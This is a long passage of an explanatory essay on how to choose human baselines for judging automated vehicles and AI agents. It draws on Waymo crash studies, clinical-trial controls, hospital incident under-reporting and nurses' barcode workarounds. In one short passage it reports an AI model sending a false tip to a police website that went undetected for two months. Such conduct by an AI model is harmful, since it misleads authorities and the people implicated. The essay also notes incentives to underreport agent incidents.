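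*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts drawn from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but the software also had the lower injury risk in all 16 conflicts, which is more persuasive. NIEON's result shows how much attention and sobriety matter, since people died in all of the original crashes. It doesn't show how far NIEON surpasses the average driver, because the sample contains only crashes that the people involved failed to avoid.

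### What happened before the conflict

NIEON models only the response to a conflict. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, it "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test. If the software drives too fast past a school, the simulated human enters the conflict at the same speed, so the comparison can't reveal the speeding.

This omission can hide good driving as well as bad. In Waymo's simulations of the Chandler crashes, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. Those cases never became conflicts, so the comparison with NIEON does not count them in the software's favour.

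A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows the opposite problem. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from behind a large SUV near an elementary school. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that according to the company's "peer-reviewed model" a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Waymo did not name the model. If it starts the human at the car's speed, as NIEON does, the 14 mph figure describes a human who was also driving at 17 mph when the child appeared.

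A more careful human might have been driving more slowly. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided the panic stop. The car was not speeding. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, though a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

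A rough calculation suggests that approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 might have prevented the collision. At a given braking rate, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 289 − 36 = 253. The square of 15 is 225, so a car that started at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached the child. This ignores differences in timing.

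Caution also causes delay. *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) points out that on a narrow street lined with parked cars, a vehicle would have to go very slowly to stop for any child who suddenly came out. Reaction-time data can't determine how slow is slow enough, because someone has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety.

### A simulated driver that can change its mind

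In June 2026 Waymo announced a more elaborate reference model called ReD (Reference Driver), which comes from research with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research in detail. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep surprise low. "Surprise" here covers unwanted outcomes as well as unexpected events, so an imminent crash counts as very surprising to the driver.

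The model repeats the following cycle many times during a conflict:

1. It estimates where the other vehicle is from how large the vehicle looks and how fast that size is growing. It can't detect very slow growth, so it notices late when a distant car brakes.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle and favours those that obey the rules of the road. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model relies less on that assumption.
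3. It checks its current plan against these paths. The worse the plan looks, the faster surprise builds up, but the driver keeps to the plan until the total reaches a threshold.
4. At the threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans for braking and steering. It chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy, a score that weighs collisions, safety margins, speed, lane position and harsh control against one another, and also gives some credit for gaining useful information.
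5. It carries out the first step of the plan and starts again. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

NIEON always gets the best of three manoeuvres, but Schumann and colleagues wanted a model that could choose badly, reconsider and still crash, as people do. In one simulator experiment, an oncoming car veered into the participants' lane at an angle that left no clear way to avoid it, and most of them collided with it. The model collided in 82.3% of its runs. That fell to 51.6% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, so some of its collisions came from a deliberate limit on its planning.

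The researchers tuned the model by hand to human data from two kinds of conflict and then tested it on a third, in which a car turned into the driver's lane without giving way. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human medians, which is good evidence that it captures how people respond to this sort of emergency.

It is weaker evidence that the model represents a "careful and competent" driver, as Waymo calls it. The researchers fitted the model to how people behaved in simulators and on roads, without separating careful drivers from the rest. On the other hand, the model is never distracted, whereas about a tenth of the participants in one version of the third conflict crashed without any noticeable reaction. An attentive person with ordinary limits is a reasonable interpretation of "careful and competent", but is an easier standard to beat than a driver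 who plans better.

Waymo says that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risk to avoid a conflict, which would fill the gap in NIEON. However, in all three of the main published tests, another vehicle suddenly does something dangerous. Schumann and colleagues also note that the model needs further work to represent how drivers detect movement across their path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. The published version therefore couldn't settle what a careful driver would have done in Santa Monica. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can test the standard.

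### "Careful and competent" in British law

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts this standard into law. It requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement and it has taken effect.

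The two aims use different baselines. The first compares the vehicle with a standard driver, and the second compares the safety of British roads with what it would be without the vehicles, counting all current drivers, including drunk ones. A vehicle slightly better than the average driver could make the roads safer and still fall short of the first aim. A fleet as good as careful drivers could meet the first aim but fail the second if it drew so many passengers from trains that total collisions rose.

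Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they otherwise disagreed. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026) proposes a level equal to that of careful and competent drivers. It argues that this is already higher than the average, which includes skilled drivers who don't take care and drivers who are distracted or intoxicated. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard was too low for machines with such capabilities. Industry respondents objected that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and the department expects a higher standard to delay any safety benefits.

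The phrase is hard to turn into a test. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving very well, especially in critical situations. It warns that too much care makes a vehicle less useful. Members of the public at workshops for the department found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. They tended to explain it in terms of driving behavior rather than crash rates, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as the benchmark.

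Two models of the same human standard can differ widely. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping includes two simulated drivers, both meant to be competent and careful. Olleja and colleagues tested them on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. On average, one model braked 0.5 seconds later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three cases. The other braked 0.7 seconds earlier, sometimes when the car cutting in had barely moved sideways. The three crashes make the first model look worse than it is, because the sample included only cases in which the real driver avoided a crash. But the models' average braking times still differ by more than a second, so the choice of model could determine whether a manufacturer's car looks unsafe or excellent.

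### Usual care in clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they design a control group. Patients in the group can receive either usual care, meaning whatever their doctors would have done anyway, or a fixed protocol. A protocol is easier to describe and repeat, but perhaps few doctors follow it in practice.

A famous dispute about this concerned acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and patients often need a ventilator. Doctors have to choose the tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath. Large breaths can injure the lungs, while small ones may leave too much carbon dioxide in the blood. In 2000 the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals funded by the National Institutes of Health, reported a trial of 861 patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The network randomly assigned patients to initial tidal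 volumes of 6 or 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, which is calculated from height and sex. In the 6-millilitre group 31.0% died, compared with 39.8% in the 12-millilitre group, and the network stopped the trial early because the benefit of smaller breaths was clear.

Two years later, in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine*, Eichacker and colleagues compared this trial with four others. Two of the five trials had found that small breaths saved lives, and three had not. They argued that the control groups explained the difference. In the two successful trials, the control patients' lungs were under higher pressure than most doctors allowed at the time. Patients had been receiving about 10 millilitres per kilogram on average before they joined the ARDS Network trial, so the trial increased the volume for many patients in one group and reduced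 it in the other. It could have shown that 12 millilitres per kilogram was harmful without showing that 6 was better than what doctors were already doing.

The network's investigators replied that 12 millilitres per kilogram of predicted weight was within normal practice. Doctors traditionally used 10 to 15 millilitres per kilogram of actual weight, and these patients' actual weight was about a fifth higher than their predicted weight, so the trial's 12 was equal to about 10 per kilogram of actual weight. The investigators also said that no level of lung pressure was known to be safe. A later analysis by Hager and colleagues (2005) supported them on this point, because small breaths seemed to help even patients whose lung pressure was not high.

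Deans and colleagues raised a different objection in 2007, that the trial had replaced doctors' judgement with a fixed volume in both groups. Doctors had been adjusting the volume to the patient, with smaller breaths for stiffer lungs. A third group, treated as its doctors saw fit, could have shown whether either fixed volume was better than their judgement. The trial gave convincing evidence that 6 is better than 12, and small breaths became standard treatment, but it gave only indirect evidence about how many lives the change would save compared with care at the time. The dispute halted the network's next trial for about a year while federal officials reviewed both trials.

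Usual care differs between hospitals and can change during a trial, so a treatment may beat it in one place and not in another. A company testing an agent faces a similar problem if it lets its human team work normally, because the result may hold only for that team and that period. If managers instead tell the team to follow the manual exactly during the pilot, they are comparing the agent with a protocol that the team will abandon afterwards.

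### The candidates side by side

| Human baseline | What the organisation must measure | What it is good for | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure followed perfectly | The results when people carry out every step, usually in a staged test | Checking compliance; finding steps that the agent skips | Few people may work this way; a manager can block any agent by citing the manual, or write a weak manual that any agent can match |
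| Ideal performer, such as NIEON | Real people's responses when they are attentive, plus a model that removes their lapses | Showing how much harm attention could prevent; judging single incidents | It may cover only part of the task; the developer can adjust its strictness; it can delay a system that would already reduce harm |
| Careful and competent performer | Agreed behaviors or a reference model, tested against real people | Legal and professional standards; deciding who is at fault | Two models with the same label can differ widely; a developer can choose the one its system beats |
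| Average performer | Error rates across a stated population, corrected for missing reports and for how hard the tasks are | Estimating the effect of replacing many people | Very bad performers lower the standard; the agent may get the easier cases |
| Process as practised here | Observed work and checks in this organisation, including busy periods | Predicting whether a switch would make results better or worse | People behave differently when someone is watching; neglect makes the baseline easier to beat |
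| Best feasible alternative, including a repaired human process | A pilot of the repair, with its cost and the date it could start | Choosing how to spend the money; separating the agent's benefit from that of a better check | Opponents can invent a repair that nobody will fund; supporters can leave out a cheap one |
| Not doing the task | The harm from leaving it undone, and the agent's errors, costs and access | Backlogs, night work and tasks that nobody has time for | Any useful output looks like a gain; the organisation may overlook new risks, or a person who would have done the task later |

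## Correcting for incidents that go unreported

Any baseline that uses measured human performance needs a count of human mistakes, and most organisations get theirs from incident reports. The count is too low if people don't notice a mistake or don't think it is worth reporting. The capture rate is the share of incidents that a reporting system records. If the capture rate is higher for an agent than for staff, raw reports make the agent look worse than it is relative to the staff, and can rank the two in the wrong order.

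### Tracing harm through hospital systems

Measuring a capture rate requires finding incidents without relying on the reports. The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this in hospitals twice. Its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* describes the more recent study, which took a random sample of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2018. Nurses screened the medical records for clues, such as a note that a patient had fallen, and physicians read the flagged records to decide whether the patient's care had caused harm. They found 299 harm events, and a quarter of the patients had suffered at least one.

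In 2023 the inspector general asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each event, and 154 hospitals answered for 266 events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that the hospitals had captured 94 of these events (35%) and missed 49%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the inspector general could not tell what had happened with the other 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%, depending on how many of the unclear events the hospitals had captured. The events were almost seven years old by publication, so this range may not describe hospitals today.

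Concealment explains little of the gap, at least by the hospitals' own account. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons staff gave. They did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because the event was a known side effect or complication. They could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease, and 16% were of a kind their hospital did not normally record (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). They accepted that their systems should have captured 8%. A further 4% happened after the patient had gone home.

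The hospitals and the inspector general disagreed about what to count. The inspector general counted any undesirable outcome of care that the underlying disease had not caused, "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). Its physicians judged that 56% of the harm events were not preventable, so a nurse could leave an event unreported, such as a common side effect of a correctly prescribed drug, without hiding a mistake.

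The earlier study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), traced harm events from October 2008 and found that incident reporting systems captured only 14% of them. Staff did not think they had to report 61% of all the harm events, and another 25% were of a kind they commonly reported but had not reported this time. The 2025 figure of at least 35% also counts other surveillance, such as automatic alerts and reviews of medical records. Record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events in the later study, so although the rise suggests real progress, part of it may come from counting more systems.

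The capture rate also depends on which records a researcher uses. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined whether hospitals had reported the 94 captured events to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required them to report 15, of which they reported 5. They also voluntarily reported 7 of the others. A researcher relying on outside reports would therefore have seen at most 12 of the 266 events, or under 5%, leaving aside confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to their states had contributed to patients' deaths.

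### The correction

Let *a* be the agent's true incident rate and *h* the human one, and let *c_a* and *c_h* be the two capture rates. A reporting system records only the captured share of each, so the reported rates are:

reported agent rate = a × c_a

reported human rate = h × c_h

Dividing the first line by the second gives the reported ratio, which is (a/h) × (c_a/c_h). Multiplying both sides by c_h/c_a leaves the true ratio:

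a/h = reported ratio × (c_h/c_a)

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent book follow-up tests for some patients while clerks book them for the rest. The hospital's incident system records 4 harmful booking mistakes per 1,000 tasks for the agent and 3 for the clerks, so the agent appears to be a third worse. The hospital believes the system captures 95% of the agent's mistakes, because the software logs every booking. For the clerks, it assumes a capture rate within the inspector general's range. The booking figures are invented.

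| | Agent | Clerks, if 51% captured | Clerks, if 35% captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported mistakes per 1,000 tasks | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated true mistakes per 1,000 tasks | 4.2 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Agent's true rate divided by the clerks' | | 0.72 | 0.49 |

After the correction, the agent makes between about half and three-quarters as many harmful mistakes as the clerks. The hospital can rank the two without knowing the clerks' capture rate exactly, because the agent makes fewer harmful mistakes whenever that rate is below three-quarters of the agent's, or about 71% here. A manager may find it easier to judge whether clerks report fewer than seven in ten of their harmful mistakes than to estimate the exact share.

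### When the correction misleads

The formula works only if both sides count the same kind of event. If the hospital records an agent's mistake whenever a booking differs from the doctor's order, but a clerk's mistake only when a patient is harmed, adjusting for capture rates won't make the two counts comparable. The hospital first has to apply one definition to both. It also has to remove false reports, because the formula treats them as real incidents. If one of the agent's 4 reported mistakes turns out to be a booking that the doctor had changed by phone, the agent's estimated true rate falls from 4.2 to 3.2.

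The choice of definition also changes the capture rate. If the hospital excludes every event that staff refused to call harm, that removes 46% of the missed 49%, or about 23 of every 100 events, and leaves 77. The capture rate then rises to between 45% and 66%, and the clerks' true rate falls to between about 4.5 and 6.6 mistakes per 1,000. The agent still does better than the clerks, but only slightly at the low end of that range.

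A single capture rate can also mislead if people report serious incidents more reliably than minor ones. Suppose the clerks' 3 reported mistakes consist of 1 serious and 2 minor ones, and the system captures 90% of serious mistakes but only 30% of minor ones. The clerks' true rates are then 1.1 serious and 6.7 minor mistakes per 1,000 tasks, and the overall capture rate is 39%. If the hospital applies that 39% to serious mistakes, it will estimate that the clerks make 2.6 per 1,000 tasks instead of 1.1. An agent that makes 2 serious mistakes per 1,000 tasks would then look safer than the clerks, although it makes nearly twice as many.

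The hospital also can't assume that people report serious incidents more reliably than minor ones. Drivers report injuries to the police more often than dents, but the hospitals in the inspector general's study were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

Borrowing a capture rate from elsewhere is even riskier, because rates vary widely. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that, even within the inspector general's study, teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals 46%. Reporting rates vary more among nursing homes. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers falls that put residents in hospital between July 2022 and June 2023. Homes had to include these falls in their assessments of residents. NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) reports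 that the unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

The verdict on the booking agent depends on which of these two shares is used. With South Dakota's capture rate of 79%, the clerks' true rate would be 3.8 mistakes per 1,000, and the agent's 4.2 would be worse. With Washington's 36%, the clerks' rate would be 8.3, and the agent would make about half as many mistakes. The capture rates differed this much even though all of these homes were reporting the same kind of accident under the same federal rules. A firm that pays invoices has much less reason to think that a hospital's capture rate applies to its own clerks, and the hospital in the example was already applying a rate for clinical harm to bookings.

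### Robotaxis and the crashes people don't report

Road safety researchers face the same problem when they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. The US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. For driverless cars, the rule at first covered any contact that caused, or allegedly caused, any damage. A human driver in California has to tell the police about a crash without injuries only if it causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many drivers don't report it even then.

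*Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reporting thresholds from underreporting. A threshold determines which crashes belong in the data, and underreporting leaves some of those crashes out. Thresholds differ between states. Arizona's is $300, while Pennsylvania requires a report only if a vehicle has to be towed.

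All the authors work at Waymo, but they used public data, and their results show how uncertain the correction is for minor crashes. In 2022, police records showed 4.10 crashes per million miles for passenger vehicles on American streets other than motorways. A study for NHTSA estimated that 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Correcting for this raises the human rate to 8.94. Another study, which used cars fitted with cameras and sensors, estimated that 84% of damage-only crashes go unreported, which raises the rate to 19.8. A company could more than double the human baseline by choosing the second estimate.

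The paper also identifies an error in earlier studies that is unrelated to missing reports. For human drivers, those studies counted crashes per mile, but for automated cars they counted each vehicle in a crash. Crashes nationally involve an average of 1.78 vehicles, so the error makes the human rate look little more than half its real size and automated cars look worse by comparison.

Waymo's researchers found the comparison of minor crashes inconclusive for these reasons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered the company's first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes of any severity in three comparisons and no significant difference in three others. Its rate of crashes with a reported injury was 85% below the corrected human rate. Scanlon and colleagues recommend concentrating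 on severe outcomes, because fewer severe crashes go unreported and the thresholds used in the Waymo and human data are easier to match.

Police records still miss some severe crashes. The NHTSA study estimated that the police don't hear about 6% of seriously injured people. In San Francisco, however, 39% of vehicle occupants with severe crash injuries in hospital records had no police report. The city's definition of "severe" included any visit to a trauma centre, which may explain some of the difference. An analyst who used the 6% figure in San Francisco could still set the human baseline much too low.

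### Filtering the agent's reports instead

Researchers can also remove the automated cars' trivial crashes and leave the human figures unadjusted. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They began with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped about a quarter of these, mostly because they happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or were not really crashes, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car.

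For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to ignore the car's expensive sensors and the famous name on its side, since either might prompt a report that an ordinary driver wouldn't make. Two of the three authors had to agree on each judgement, and all three discussed any cases left unresolved. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%.

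The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo had 64 crashes that passed the test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

The filter determines whether Waymo's cars appear to crash more or less often than people do. Before filtering, the researchers' data included 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that rate with the police data would suggest that Waymo's cars crash almost twice as often as people do.

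To match the human rate, about 203 of Waymo's crashes would have had to pass the test, so the researchers would have had to be wrong about some 139 of the 308 they dismissed. The crash descriptions are vague and companies redacted parts of nearly all of them, so some judgements are surely mistaken, but an error on that scale seems unlikely. The police were in fact involved in 16% of the incidents that the researchers considered too minor to report. If that share also holds for Waymo's driverless cars, adding those crashes back would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

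The filter may even favor human drivers too much, because a reasonable person probably reports more crashes than real drivers do, and every extra crash that passes the test raises Waymo's rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure means little because only two Waymo crashes there passed the test.

Teoh and colleagues were not fully independent of Waymo, since two of them had worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons. But they used a different method from Waymo's and reached a similar conclusion. They also warn that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow.

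### The latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or death is 95% lower.

The human figure of 3.77 includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without it, the human figure would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be smaller, but Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo applies no correction to serious crashes, so the human rate there is probably too low and the comparison somewhat biased against Waymo.

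Neither correction accounts for how many people were at risk in each car. In the insurance institute's data, the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the company's 64 crashes, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it. This explains part of Waymo's advantage in injuries, even if reporting is complete on both sides.

A change in reporting rules makes trends in minor crashes harder to interpret. Waymo (2025) notes that an amended version of NHTSA's order took effect after 16 June 2025. The amendment introduced damage thresholds closer to those police use for human drivers, so reports of minor crashes can now fall even if the driving doesn't improve. Companies must still report crashes with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, so those figures should be more stable.

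### What an agent's log can miss

The booking agent looked better than the clerks partly because the hospital assumed that it would detect 95% of the agent's mistakes. A complete log doesn't justify that assumption. If the agent books a scan of the wrong knee, the log will record a successful booking. The hospital will detect the mistake only when a patient, a doctor or a monitoring system notices it.

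Incidents can take a long time to detect. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that one of its models had sent a false tip to a police website in July, and the police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

The hospital can calculate how much the comparison depends on capturing 95% of the agent's mistakes. If the clerks' true rate is 5.9 mistakes per 1,000, the hospital must capture more than 68% of the agent's mistakes for the agent to have the lower rate. If the clerks' true rate is 8.6 per 1,000, the threshold is about 47%.

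Mistakes by self-driving cars are relatively easy to detect. Sensors can register a collision, and often another driver can complain about it. Waymo considers it "highly unlikely" that its figures omit any crash with an injury or an airbag deployment. This is plausible, especially as NHTSA can investigate gaps in a company's reports. By contrast, when an agent pays the wrong supplier, nobody may notice until the correct supplier asks for payment.

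Even the crash data have many classification problems. General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise, both filed reports on each Cruise crash, and Waymo's contractor duplicated reports on crashes in supervised cars. Counting records would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%. In 107 of the 977 incidents, the automation was not driving. Waymo marks the severity of a possibly serious crash as "unknown" if it can't get a police report in time. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers, so reclassifying three more as serious would lower it to about 90%.

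The choice to attribute an incident to a person or to an agent can have a larger effect. Amazon described the Kiro outage as user error, while the newspaper's sources considered it an AI incident. A company that files such cases under "human" lowers the agent's count and raises the human one. Raising the capture rate doesn't fix this, because the incident is already recorded under the wrong heading.

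Companies may also withhold what they know. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues recount that NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had failed to report the crash fully. A count of reports would have included the crash, but a researcher relying on Cruise's report could have badly misjudged how severe the crash was.

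People who run agents have a motive to underreport incidents, just as nursing homes do. HHS OIG says that homes may hesitate to report falls that would lower their published quality scores. Similarly, a team that has promised its managers a safe agent may be reluctant to classify a strange action as an incident rather than a harmless glitch.

The hospital could measure both capture rates the way the inspector general did. Reviewers would take random samples of completed bookings from the agent and the clerks, judge them all by the same definition of a mistake without seeing the incident reports, and then check how many of the mistakes they found had been reported. Ideally they wouldn't know who had made each booking.

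Harmful mistakes are rare, which makes the incident system's capture rate hard to estimate. At 5 per 1,000 tasks, a review of 2,000 of the clerks' bookings would find about 10. If the incident system had recorded 4 of those, the best estimate of its capture rate would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. If the capture rate were 74%, the clerks' true rate would be 4.1 mistakes per 1,000, just below the agent's 4.2, so even a review of this size might not show which is safer. With a much larger sample, the hospital could compare the two true rates directly, without the incident reports or the correction.

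## When an informal workaround counts as a failure

Reviewers who compare an agent's bookings with the clerks' will find some that were correct but broke procedure. For example, a clerk whose login had expired may have booked a scan under a colleague's name. The reviewers have to decide whether that counts as a mistake, and then judge the agent by the same standard.

### Errors, workarounds, violations and exceptions

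A workaround is an informal departure from the prescribed way of working that gets someone past an obstacle to the task. The clerk with the expired login used a workaround. An error is unintended, as when a clerk picks the wrong J. Smith from a list. A nurse who signs out morphine and keeps it commits a violation for personal gain. A sanctioned exception breaks no rule, because someone with the authority to approve it did so in advance.

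Motives are often mixed. Developers who switch off a coding agent's approval requests may want to finish the job, go home early, or both. Watching the behavior may not be enough to classify it. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, sometimes needed the reported cause as well. It counted skipping the check of a patient's identity band as a workaround when the obstacle was the time the check took.

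The label given to a workaround affects what managers should do next. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that distinguishes human error, at-risk behavior and reckless behavior. Most workarounds are at-risk behavior, which comes partly from a bad system and partly from a risky choice, so managers should remove the obstacle as well as coach the person.

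The same act can be a workaround in one hospital and the official procedure in another, so nobody can score an apparent departure from procedure, by a nurse or an agent, without knowing the local rules. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), the protocol for a Dutch study, describes two examples. In some of the hospitals, staff attached short-stay surgical patients' wristbands to the medicine cart rather than to the patients. One hospital told nurses to leave a sleeping patient's medicine at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning. American researchers had classified both keeping barcodes on carts and recording medicine early as workarounds.

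### Barcodes on door frames

Hospitals scan barcodes to make sure medicines reach the right patients. A nurse scans the packet and the patient's wristband, and a computer alerts the nurse if they don't match the doctor's order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of computer records.

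They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, nurses recorded a medicine as given before the patient had taken it. In the remaining seven, staff took unauthorised steps. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, supply cupboards and carts, or wore them on their sleeves, and scanned the copies instead of the patients. Some scanned one packet several times when a dose needed several packets, so the computer couldn't detect that one of the others was the wrong strength.

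The team also listed 31 causes, most of them to do with equipment or organisation. Batteries died, carts were too big for patients' rooms, patients soaked or chewed their wristbands, and labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode on some packets.

In the computer records, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patients. For more than three-quarters of the medicine overrides, they reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan. These percentages don't measure how often nurses used workarounds. An override is recorded with a reason and can be the right response to a torn label. Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode on the door frame is one of the riskiest practices, but it triggers no alert, and the log shows a perfect bedside check.

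Observers in the Netherlands found workarounds far more often. Between 2014 and 2016, trained pharmacy students accompanied nurses in four hospitals as they gave 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018). The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observers were recording. A later analysis, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), reports at least one workaround for 3,633 doses, or 62.7% (the 2018 summary gives 66%). The team had assumed 8% when planning the study. The most common kind of workaround, at 36%, was departing from the procedure altogether, for example by scanning nothing. Another 28% were problems with scanning the patient, such as a missing wristband.

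According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), researchers in Norway who watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines also saw departures from the barcode policy in more than half of their observations.

In the Dutch hospitals, doses with a workaround had about three times the odds of an error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). This strong association probably overstates how many errors the workarounds caused. Omissions, in which the patient never got a prescribed medicine, made up 78% of the errors. A scan checks the medicine in the nurse's hand, so it offers less protection against a dose that the nurse never picks up. An overloaded nurse may well both skip scans and miss doses. Workarounds were much more likely when there were six or more patients per nurse than when there were five or fewer (odds ratio 5.61), and the adjustments planned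 in the protocol did not include the number of patients per nurse.

The definitions may also have inflated the association. The protocol's list of workarounds includes a disturbed nurse who "forgets patient or gives medication twice". Most people would call that an error, and a forgotten patient is also an omission, so the same event could count as both a workaround and an error. The three largest groups of workarounds make up 75% of the total, so cases like this make up at most about a quarter.

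The students had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. This suggests that few of the errors threatened serious harm, although students may not recognise every danger. Scanning seems to help despite the workarounds. Earlier studies cited in the protocol found errors in 14.4% of doses before hospitals introduced scanning and 9.9% afterwards. Nurses in those hospitals presumably worked around their scanners too, so scanning without workarounds might reduce errors further.

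### What happens when everyone follows the rules

A hospital could respond by making nurses carry out every step every time. Trade unions have had workers in other industries do the same. In July 1968 PATCO, the American air traffic controllers' union, told its members to keep aircraft exactly as far apart as the regulations required. Long delays followed, because airports had come to depend on controllers allowing smaller gaps.

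The delays didn't show that smaller gaps were safe. A union that works to rule also chooses when to do so and has an incentive to apply the rules awkwardly, so its action probably exaggerates how much normal service depends on bending them. But it does show that if everyone had followed the written procedure, the service would have been different from the one passengers were used to.

Hospital staff bend rules for the same reason. On the English children's wards that Sutherland and colleagues observed, nurses had to keep medicines secure and often couldn't find the keys. All the staff described medicines arriving late because nobody could get at them. Some nurses carried ampoules of salbutamol, which eases breathing, in their pockets. Others left a pack at the nurses' station because, one nurse explained, there was always someone around. Strict enforcement would keep the salbutamol safer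 from theft, but a breathless child would sometimes have to wait while a nurse looked for the keys.

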